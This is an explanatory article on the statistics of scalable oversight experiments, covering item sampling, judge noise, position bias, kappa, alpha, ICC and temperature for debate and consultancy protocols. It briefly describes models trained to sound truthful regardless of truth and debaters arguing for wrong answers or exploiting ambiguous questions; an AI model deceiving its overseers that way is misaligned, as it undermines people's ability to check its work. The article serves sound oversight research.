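# Statistical power and judge reliability in small-sample scalable oversight experiments

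## How oversight protocols are compared and where chance enters

Scalable oversight is the task of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check alone. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training moves the model toward outputs that score well. This works only as far as the raters can tell true answers from false ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that when raters cannot do this, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Researchers have therefore proposed procedures in which strong AI systems help a weaker supervisor reach a sound verdict. To test whether such a procedure helps, researchers need questions whose answers they already know.

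A typical experiment uses two-choice questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) drew 128 questions for each of nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Where a dataset offered more than two options, they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. Each question, with its candidate answers and known correct answer, is an item, and n is the number of items. A judge, either a person or a large language model (LLM), picks an answer to each item, with or without help from stronger experts. The outcome is judge accuracy, the share of items the judge answers correctly. A judge who guesses at random would score 50% on average.

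The experts need an advantage over the judge. Michael and colleagues created one by hiding information. They used questions about long science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset, and the experts read the story while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge rarely reveals the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) relied on a gap in ability and hid no information from the judge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert, and the judges were laypeople or less capable models.

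### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

A protocol is the procedure by which the judge gets help before answering. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two experts argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Its proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that the expert with the true answer tends to win. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question the expert. Researchers assign the expert the right and wrong answers equally often. In direct answering, the baseline, the judge sees the question and the two options and chooses without an expert's help.

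Comparing debate with direct answering tests whether the experts' help benefits the judge, while comparing it with consultancy tests whether having an opponent helps beyond hearing one expert at length. Direct answering also shows how much the judge knew beforehand, which matters when the questions may have been in an LLM judge's training data.

In consultancy, the consultant defends the correct answer half the time, so that a judge gains nothing by trusting it blindly. A judge who always believes the consultant is right exactly as often as the consultant is defending the truth. That would be 100% of the time if the consultant always got the correct answer, but it is 50% under the even split, the same as guessing. Debate has one advocate on each side, so blind trust doesn't help there either, and the two protocols start from the same prior odds. Michael and colleagues also meant consultancy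 to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the model argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths and the human has only its claims to rely on.

Some experiments assigned the consultant's side at random. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and Kenton and colleagues instead ran every item twice, once with the consultant on each side, and averaged the results. Running both sides is better for a small experiment. With 100 random assignments, the number of truthful consultants has a standard deviation of 5, so one experiment might easily draw 45 and another 55. A judge who always believed the consultant would then score 45% in the first experiment and 55% in the second.

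Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues concede. For that reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy, in which the expert argues for the answer it reached itself. On Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, the expert model's own answer was correct 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 88% under open consultancy but 50% under assigned sides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to ordinary chatbot use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, but a chatbot usually argues for the answer it computed to be right. A gain of debate over assigned consultancy therefore measures protection against an expert who is wrong half the time, and it may shrink or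 vanish against one who is mostly right.

### One item, from the draw to the verdict

In a debate experiment like the one Khan and colleagues ran on QuALITY questions, chance enters before anyone has argued, because the experiment includes some questions and leaves out thousands of other conceivable ones. Some questions can be settled by one quotable sentence, which suits debate, while others need a sense of the whole plot, and a different draw of 100 would have a different mix. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalizes this by treating the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen, infinite population of questions, whose average score is what the researcher wants to know. This assumption is often optimistic. Carro and colleagues wrote their 100 items by hand, ten on each of ten scientific topics, and items on the same topic are likely to resemble each other, so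 the 100 items may carry less information than 100 independent draws.

Next, two copies of one model act as the experts. Each receives the story, an assigned answer and the rules, and over three rounds they write arguments of up to 150 words. The finished text is called a transcript. LLMs generate text by random sampling, so a second debate on the same question would run differently. The debater with the correct answer might find the decisive passage in one debate and miss it in the next. This variation matters for the verdict. When Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong, they found that the most common cause of error was a weak case from the correct side, usually because it chose poor quotations. They had already generated 16 candidate arguments at each step and kept the most persuasive, which improves the arguments in general but does not remove chance from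 the result. If T is the number of transcripts per item and protocol, an experiment with T = 1 cannot distinguish a hard question from an unlucky debate.

A judge may answer differently when asked again about the same transcript. This variation is judge noise, and K denotes the number of judgments per transcript. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the order of the responses changed at random between trials, so the figure may combine noise with reactions to order. It is still large enough to matter when a study asks each question once. With human judges, K is almost always 1 because people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, as Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring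 all the noises of LLM Evals*, so a second verdict from the same person is not independent of the first.

Finally, the result can depend on which judge the researcher chose. Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to several judge models and got a different accuracy from each. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and, on weaker evidence, lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4. Whether such differences count as chance depends on the claim. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the judge model as a deliberate choice, and a researcher who claims only that debate helps GPT-5.2 can do the same. A researcher who claims that debate helps weak judges in general has in effect drawn one judge from a population, and a different draw could have reversed the finding. Adding items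 does not reduce this uncertainty. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that, for benchmarks scored by an LLM, the part of the error that comes from judges favouring different systems shrinks only when the researcher adds judges. In experiments with people, differences between judges are usually hard to separate from noise in each judge's verdicts. Each of Carro and colleagues' participants evaluated a single debate, so a wrong verdict could reflect a poor judge or an occasional mistake by a good one.

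### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Averaging reduces chance errors because they occur in both directions, but it doesn't reduce systematic errors, which always occur in the same direction. The best-documented systematic error among LLM judges is position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because it appears first or second.

A judge that recognises the correct answer on 60 items out of 100 and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 40 would score 100% if the researcher always listed the correct answer first, but 60% if it always came second. Asking the judge fifty times per item would change neither score, and its matching verdicts would make it look highly reliable.

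Experimental design can correct for the effect of debater order. Khan and colleagues had the LLM judge assess each debate twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order, then checked whether running both orders would have changed the results. Average accuracy stayed about the same and its variance fell slightly, so they concluded that randomising is enough. It is enough for the average, since the imaginary judge scores 80% on average either way. But randomising leaves the outcome of each of the 40 doubtful items to chance, which adds a standard deviation of about 3 points to the score, whereas swapping gives each of those items exactly half credit. The added noise would be negligible with thousands of judgments, but with 100 items it seems worth judging each debate twice.

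Position bias also varies between judges, and a researcher cannot rely on an earlier measurement even for the same judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined cases in which a judge's preference between two summaries changed when their order changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later summary both times in 794 of 908 such cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases and a much weaker lean toward the later position. GPT-4o-mini also leaned toward the later position, but Yagubyan, using different tasks and a different prompt, reports that the same model preferred the first. Subtracting one protocol's accuracy from another's does not reliably cancel the bias. Kenton and colleagues found it stronger in debate than in their other protocols, so an unbalanced order could create or hide a difference between protocols.

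Other systematic errors need their own remedies. LLM judges tend to favour longer text, so Khan and colleagues capped transcripts at 900 words and allowed the lone consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150. Repetition cannot correct for a faulty question. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In 6 of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had exploited the ambiguity.

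### Standard error, p-value and power

Suppose a judge reads debates on 100 items, answers each item once, and gets 80 right. The standard error is the typical distance between measured and true accuracy due to chance. For independent items scored right or wrong, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of items. Here that is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, which is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. With one transcript and one verdict per item, this figure already includes chance variation in which items were drawn, what the experts wrote and how the judge answered, but not variation from the choice of judge.

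A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measurement, which here gives a range of about 72% to 88%. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of experiments. Testing 100 items is therefore enough to show that this judge beats guessing, but not to determine whether its true accuracy is nearer 75% or 85%.

Comparing protocols is harder, because both measurements are uncertain. The quantity of interest is the protocol effect, the difference in expected judge accuracy between two protocols over the whole population of items. Let the same judge score 72% by direct answering on a separate set of 100 items, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The observed difference is 8 points, and its standard error is the square root of 4² + 4.5², about 6. The 95% interval for the effect then runs from roughly −4 to +20 points. (Running both protocols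 on the same items usually narrows this interval.)

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true effect were zero. Here it is about 0.18. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one would not be significant. It would not show that debate is useless either, because the interval includes an effect of 20 points. Because the calculation assumes that debate has no effect, 0.18 is not the probability that this assumption is true.

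How much a non-significant result tells us depends on power, the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. If debate truly added 8 points, this design would reach significance only about one time in four. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the design detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. At that power and the 5% significance level, it is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, or 17 points here. A researcher who expects debate to add 5 or 10 points should know before collecting any data that this design would probably miss the effect.

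### The same items, or new items of the same kind

Calling a result reliable can mean that running the experiment again on the same items would give the same result, or that the result would hold on new items of the same kind. The evidence for one of these claims can be strong while the evidence for the other is weak.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. NIST's web summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only the latter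 has to allow for the selection of the questions.

Wang gives an example with no judge noise. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and both give the same answers every time. B's lead will recur on every rerun with the same questions, but it is no evidence that B is better in general, because drawing another 100 questions moves a score by about 5 in either direction.

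A judge that answers 80 of 100 items correctly could be steady, always right on those 80 items and always wrong on the other 20, or wavering, with an 80% chance of being right on every item. When they rejudge the same transcripts, the steady judge scores 80 again, while the wavering judge's score varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. On new items, both have a standard error of 4 points. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from a single pass through the items, and most real judges probably lie somewhere between them.

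Judge noise is therefore the only source of chance in a rerun with the same items, transcripts and judge. If the experts write new transcripts, chance differences in their writing also affect the result. A claim about new items is subject to both sources, and to chance in which items were drawn. Sometimes only the fixed items matter, and Wang gives the examples of a driving theory test with published questions and particular open problems in mathematics. This is hardly ever true of oversight experiments, because the answers to their test questions are already known and researchers want to learn about questions nobody has checked. For those questions, repeated judgments reduce only part of the error. A thousand verdicts per item would establish the wavering judge's accuracy almost exactly, but would leave the steady judge's standard error on new items at 4 points.

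## Measuring how consistent the judge is

Before the main experiment, researchers can run a small pilot in which the judge reads the same transcripts several times, to find out how much of the error comes from the judge. They can use the verdicts to estimate judge noise and calculate a reliability coefficient, which measures how closely repeated measurements agree. The pilot also shows how large a difference between protocols can appear when no true difference exists.

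### Setting up the pilot

A team that plans to compare debate with consultancy might take 100 items of the kind it will use later, generate one transcript per item under each protocol, and collect several verdicts on every transcript. The model version, prompt and temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are) stay the same throughout. Every judgment starts in a fresh conversation so that the judge cannot copy its earlier verdict. Some services store answers and return them when an identical request arrives, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched this caching off before rerunning their judges.

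Randomizing the order of the debaters between trials, as Yagubyan did, mixes noise with position bias. A pilot can separate the two by collecting, say, three verdicts in each order. Disagreement among verdicts in the same order is noise, and a difference between the averages for the two orders is position bias.

The team should save every verdict, not just the majority, along with the item, transcript, order, time and provider. The provider may matter because several companies often host the same open-weight model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three judge models assessed the same 200 proofs in four runs. The agreement score had a standard deviation across runs of 1.1 points for the model served almost entirely by one provider and 2.4 points for a model spread over ten, though three models are too few to rule out coincidence. *Most of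 the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) bases its noise estimate on two runs, in which 221 of 4,116 outcomes changed, and warns that a temporary service problem during one run would look the same as a noisier model. Having thousands of outcomes doesn't remove this risk, because there are still only two runs. Making more than two passes and interleaving them is safer, because a temporary problem would then affect all of them alike.

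Some outputs will contain no readable verdict, and the team needs to decide how to count them before it sees the results. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 210 short science answers against ten-point checklists, and 30 of its outputs could not be parsed. With a pass mark of five points, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right in 92.8% of the readable cases, or 79.5% of all cases if the unreadable ones count as errors.

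*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes an open-source library that automates some of these checks, including stability under repeated sampling. People remember their earlier verdicts, so researchers running a pilot with human judges usually give the same transcript to several judges instead of asking one judge repeatedly. Disagreement between judges probably overstates how much one judge's verdicts on the same transcript would vary.

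### Comparing a protocol with itself

If the judge evaluates the same debates twice, the researcher can treat the two passes as if they came from different protocols and compute the difference in accuracy. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise.

Suppose a judge evaluates the same 100 debates twice, getting about 80 right on each pass, and 12 debates are judged correctly on one pass but not the other. In a real comparison, these 12 would be discordant items, judged correctly under one protocol and wrongly under the other. If 8 of them are judged correctly on the first pass and 4 on the second, the first "protocol" wins by 4 points. Each of the 12 is equally likely to be correct on either pass, so the difference has a standard deviation of about √12, or 3.5 points, and roughly one self-comparison in twenty will show a gap of 7 points or more. Judge noise alone can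 therefore easily produce a 5-point lead for debate over consultancy when each transcript receives only one verdict.

The experts can also write new debates on the same items for the second pass. The gap between the two passes then includes random variation in the transcripts, so it better indicates how much the results might change if another team repeated the whole experiment.

A judge's total score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many individual verdicts change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when the LLM judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chatbot prompts, was rerun with no changes, the total score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the prompt outcomes changed, mostly cancelling each other out. Having the judge return only a label changed 28.2 percentage points more outcomes than the plain rerun did and lowered the total by 4.09 points, so this change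 had a larger effect than noise alone would.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) tests a team of LLM agents that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Some agents act only after the ranking is finished, so removing them cannot affect it. Yet when the researchers removed these agents one at a time and reran the system, the share of 624 patients whose correct diagnosis was ranked first changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. These runs were in effect accidental comparisons of the system with itself, but someone who didn't know how it worked might have concluded that the removed agent had been doing harm.

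Scores can vary much more between runs when there are fewer items. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one identical 95-task configuration of *LiveMCPBench*, which tests how well AI agents use software tools and has an LLM as judge. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If task results were independent, the standard deviation at this average would be at most 4.7 points, the value when every task has the same chance of success. So either nearly every task was uncertain or something shifted whole runs at once. One possible cause of such a shift is the judge's list of grading criteria, which it wrote afresh each time. The agents' work also differed between runs, so the judge is responsible for only part of the spread.

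If the gap between two protocols is clearly larger than the gaps between repeat runs of the same protocol, this shows only that the protocols differ on the items tested, because rerunning a protocol on the same items doesn't measure the error that comes from sampling those items.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the simplest measure of consistency. With two passes, it is the share of transcripts that get the same verdict both times, which is 88% in the example above. With more passes, it is the share of verdict pairs that match, where each pair comes from the same transcript.

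Some studies report similar-looking figures that measure different things. Yagubyan's average flip rate of 13.6% is the share of verdicts that go against the majority. The chance that two verdicts on the same question differ is higher, between 14% and 24% depending on how the flips were spread over the questions, because either of the two can be the minority verdict. The share of transcripts with a unanimous verdict is a third measure, and it falls as the number of passes grows. A judge with 88% agreement between pairs of verdicts would be unanimous over three passes on 82% of transcripts.

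Percent agreement ignores the fact that verdicts can match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two passes if the verdicts in each were shuffled randomly among the transcripts. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies each category's share of verdicts in the first pass by its share in the second, then adds the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The table gives two cases with 100 transcripts and 90% agreement.

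| Mix of verdicts | Both passes X | Both passes Y | Passes differ | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half X, half Y | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |
| 90% X, 10% Y | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The same verdicts from an oversight experiment can produce both rows. For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time on questions whose correct answer is equally often A and B. If the researcher records which answer the judge picked, the verdicts split evenly and kappa is 0.80. If the researcher records whether the judge was right, 90% of the verdicts fall in one category and kappa is 0.44. Both codings are valid, but readers can't interpret kappa unless the paper says which one it used. Right-or-wrong coding fits a study of accuracy better, because the protocols are meant to change accuracy.

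High agreement may not indicate consistency when the verdicts are very lopsided. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a label that applies 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa suits two distinct raters, such as a judge and an answer key, because it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own mix of verdicts. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more passes. It has the same form, but it averages observed agreement over all pairs of verdicts on a transcript and calculates chance agreement from a single pooled mix. Pooling makes sense for reruns of one judge, which differ only by chance.

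Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found that Fleiss' kappa barely differed from percent agreement over five runs, and concluded that percent agreement was enough. However, they had chosen test cases with balanced labels, and their lowest agreement was 95.5%. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.91 if verdicts are evenly split between two categories, but only about 0.75 if 90% of them fall in one category.

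The gap between percentage agreement and kappa can have causes other than chance agreement. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and attribute gaps of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement. Their best judge had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. If the three possible labels (first, second or tie) were equally common, correcting for chance would lower 0.849 only to about 0.77. The percentage left out cases that people had labelled ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

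### Alpha, the intraclass correlation and averaging

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two verdicts on the same transcript, and expected disagreement is the average distance between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool. For right-or-wrong verdicts the distance is 0 or 1, and alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. Alpha is more useful when some transcripts have fewer readable verdicts than others, or when judges give graded answers. On a five-point confidence scale, for example, the researcher can count a change from 1 to 5 as worse than a change from 1 to 2.

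*MÖVE* (2026) notes that, by convention, an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good. These thresholds are not enough to predict whether an oversight experiment will work, because precision also depends on the number of items. A judge with an alpha of 0.5 can measure a protocol effect precisely if there are enough items, but thirty items are too few even for a judge with an alpha of 0.9.

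The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the most useful coefficient for designing an experiment because it divides the variance of the verdicts into parts:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + judge noise)

If a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a judge with probability p of being right on a transcript gives verdicts with variance p(1 − p). Two verdicts on that transcript differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so judge noise is half the disagreement rate. If 12 of 100 verdicts change when the same transcripts are judged again, judge noise is 0.06. The total variance for a judge that is right 80% of the time is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The remaining 0.10 is item variance, which is how much p varies between items. With one transcript per item, it also includes differences between transcripts of the same item. The reliability of a single judgment is 0.10 / 0.16, or 0.63. Fleiss' kappa is the same,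 since chance agreement is 0.68 and (0.88 − 0.68) / 0.32 is also 0.63.

Averaging several judgments reduces the noise but not the item variance. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of K judgments from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the mean = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

With four judgments, reliability is 2.5 / 2.875, or 0.87. The variances give the same result, because averaging reduces the noise variance from 0.06 to 0.015, and 0.10 / 0.115 is 0.87. Four more judgments would raise reliability only to 0.93.

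Published ICCs are labelled with two terms in brackets. The first indicates the statistical model, and the second is 1 for a single rating or k for the mean of k ratings. For reruns of one judge, the choice of model matters only if some runs score higher overall than others, because ICC(2,1) counts those differences as error and ICC(3,1) ignores them. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single ratings by people had an ICC(3,1) of only 0.49 to 0.55, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.74 to 0.78 for the mean of three such ratings. Averaging over different people also evens out their personal standards, but averaging over reruns of one judge cannot remove the effect of that judge's standards.

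A pilot gives only a rough estimate of these coefficients. When 12 of 100 verdicts change, the 95% interval for the true disagreement rate is about 7% to 20%, so the ICC could be between roughly 0.4 and 0.8.

### The reliability of a difference

The experiment measures the difference between two protocols, and differences are usually less reliable than the scores they come from. Items that are hard under consultancy tend to be hard under debate too, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the item variance. But the noise in the two sets of verdicts is independent, so its variance adds instead of canceling.

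Suppose both protocols have the variances above, 0.10 for items and 0.06 for noise. If the judge's chances of being right under debate and under consultancy have a correlation of 0.5 across items, the difference between them also has a variance of 0.10. The difference between two single verdicts has a noise variance of 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, so its reliability is 0.10 / 0.22, or 0.45, compared with 0.63 for each protocol separately. With four judgments per transcript, the noise variance falls to 0.03 and the reliability rises to 0.10 / 0.13, or 0.77, compared with 0.87 for each protocol separately.

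The variance of these differences, plus their noise, determines how precisely the experiment measures the protocol effect. The squared standard error of the effect is

(variance of the per-item differences + combined judge noise / K) / n

With 100 items, this gives a standard error of 4.7 points for one judgment per transcript and 3.6 points for four. Even unlimited judgments would only reduce it to 3.2 points. The formula does not include the reliability of each protocol's own score, so a team that reports an ICC of 0.87 for its judge under debate has not shown that it can detect a difference between debate and consultancy.

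Picking items to make the differences as reliable as possible would still be wrong. If debate helped by a more similar amount on every item, the variance of the differences might be 0.04 instead of 0.10. Reliability with one judgment would drop to 0.04 / 0.16, or 0.25, but the standard error would improve from 4.7 points to 4.0. A pilot report should therefore give the variances, so that readers can calculate any coefficient they want.

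### Measured self-consistency of LLM judges

Several studies have rerun LLM judges, but not on debates or consultancies. Haldar and Hockenmaier used three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and the table lists their results in that order. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited essay scoring by 12 models and preregistered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored other models' answers on a scale from misaligned to aligned.

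| Study | Task of the judge | Passes | Temperature | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Decide whether a summary is faithful to its article | 3 | 0.6 | Alpha 0.33, 0.63, 0.79 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Choose between two chatbot conversations | 3 | 0.6 | Alpha 0.27, 0.51, 0.56 |
| Yagubyan | Score a response from 1 to 10 | 50 | 1.0 | ICC(2,1) 0.58 and 0.77 for two models |
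| Sunkavalli | Score 977 Portuguese essays | 3 | 0.7 | Dependability of at least 0.80 from one scoring (nine models) or two (three models) |
| Norman and colleagues | Choose between two responses | 3 to 5 | 0 | Mean test–retest reliability 0.94 on MT-Bench, 0.91 on harder items (16 models) |
| Biskupski and Kleber | Detect harmful or incorrect outputs | 5 | 0 | Agreement of at least 95.5% (12 models, 3 prompts) |
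| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | Score answers for misalignment | 3 | 0 | ICC(3,1) 0.977 |

(Dependability is a relative of the ICC that measures how far a score would stay the same if the judge scored the essay again.)

The judges at temperature 0 were the most consistent, but the rows also differ in task, model and coefficient, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. The task clearly matters, since all three of Haldar and Hockenmaier's models were less consistent when comparing conversations than when checking summaries. Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict on all three passes for only 61.3% of the conversations. Adding more passes did not noticeably change the coefficients, which makes sense because extra passes help to estimate the reliability of one judgment but do not raise it.

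Noise also tends to be concentrated in some items. Yagubyan's average flip rate combines 14 questions with a mean rate of 2.9% and 15 with a mean rate of 23.6%. A pilot on a dozen convenient items could therefore draw mostly from one group and give a badly wrong estimate of the noise in the main experiment.

A judge may be less consistent on debate transcripts than on summaries, because the transcripts are long and each side tries to make its answer look right. A transcript may also contain a quotation that settles the question, which could make the judge more consistent. A coefficient measured on another task is a poor guide to which effect will be larger, so the pilot needs to use transcripts from the protocols under study.

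### Consistent judges can be wrong, and good ones can score low

In an early pilot with 20 responses, Zhu ran a judge twice and got identical scores, for a reliability coefficient of 1.000. A program that always picks the first answer would also get 1.000 because, as Zhu notes, identical scores give that coefficient whatever the quality of the judge.

Real judges come fairly close to that program. Norman and colleagues reran 16 models. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, meaning it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Its kappa against the answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

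Sunkavalli's audit found the same pattern in numerical scores. One or two scorings per essay were enough for a dependability of 0.80, yet the models' correlations with human scores were only 0.47 to 0.56. The models also differed in severity, with average scores up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. These differences accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, compared with 7.8% for random variation between repeats. The human scores came from correction platforms and also contain errors, so the models' errors are not the only reason for the low correlations. However, in only one of four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the best model came closer to one rater than the other rater did. Sunkavalli concludes that averaging repeated scores makes them more precise but does not remove their bias.

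A judge can pass a stricter test of false preferences and still be of little use. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave two models pairs of identical answers, for which the only sensible verdict is a tie. Neither model stated a preference on any of 102 pairs, under either of two sets of instructions. But when the answers differed and the instructions were strict, one of the models picked the better answer only 58.8% of the time, with ties counted as misses. A judge that calls every pair a tie would pass the test with identical answers. An oversight experiment can detect a consistent but inaccurate judge directly, by comparing its verdicts with the answer key.

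Low coefficients can mislead in the opposite direction. The wavering judge described earlier has an 80% chance of being right on every item, while a steady judge is always right on the same 80% of items. Their accuracy is the same, but the wavering judge's ICC and kappa are both 0 and the steady judge's are both 1. The wavering judge scores 0 because every item is equally difficult for it, so all its variance is noise and there is no variance between items for the coefficients to measure.

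Zhu demonstrates the effect with KR-20, a coefficient that measures how well the parts of a test agree and needs only one pass. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the checklists gave a KR-20 of 0.522, and correct verdicts on the same answers gave 0.523. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. Zhu therefore recommends also computing KR-20 on the correct verdicts, to see what an error-free judge would score on the same material. This comparison doesn't work for agreement between reruns, because correct verdicts always agree.

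Yagubyan's ICCs probably have the same problem. The responses were all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the noise in a single score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the true quality of the responses had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given an ICC of 0.92.

Kappa can mislead a team that compares the judge's consistency under two protocols. Suppose accuracy is 80% with consultancy and 90% with debate, and repeated verdicts agree 88% of the time under both. The noise is identical, but kappa is 0.63 for consultancy and 0.33 for debate, because debate produces fewer wrong verdicts and therefore less variance between items. A reader who looked only at kappa would think that debate had made the judge less consistent. Reporting accuracy, percent agreement and the noise variance alongside kappa prevents this mistake.

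All these measures also hold the wording of the judge's instructions fixed. When Yagubyan rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Zhu proposes judging the same material under several paraphrases and estimating how much of the variance comes from the wording. But in simulated studies with three paraphrases, the dependability estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, so a usable estimate would require more than three.

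## Choosing the temperature and combining repeated judgments

The judge noise in a pilot depends partly on the temperature the researchers chose. Averaging several verdicts per transcript reduces this noise without changing what the experiment measures. Lowering the temperature also makes most LLM judges more consistent, but setting it to zero and collecting one verdict per transcript can change the judge's accuracy and the size of the protocol effect, and it often leaves the experiment no more precise than before.

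### How temperature changes a verdict

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / τ) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / τ) over all tokens j)

Here zᵢ is the token's logit and τ is the temperature. A lower temperature widens the gaps between probabilities. The formula is undefined at τ = 0, so the software picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

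For a judge that answers with a single token, A or B, changing the temperature from 1 to τ raises the odds of each answer to the power 1/τ. Suppose the judge has a 60% chance of picking the right answer at temperature 1, or odds of 1.5 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance. The chance rises to 88% at 0.2 and 100% at 0. If the chance at temperature 1 is 40%, it falls to 31%, 12% and 0% at the same three temperatures.

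At temperature zero, a judge that slightly prefers one answer looks the same as a judge that is almost certain of it. Both give the same verdict on every pass and have perfect reliability coefficients, so the team cannot learn from a pilot at this setting which verdicts were close.

### Variation that remains at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but its output can still vary. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation in hosted models to server load. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which its software adds numbers. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are nearly tied,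 this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may differ too.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a large Qwen3 model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this fix increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds.

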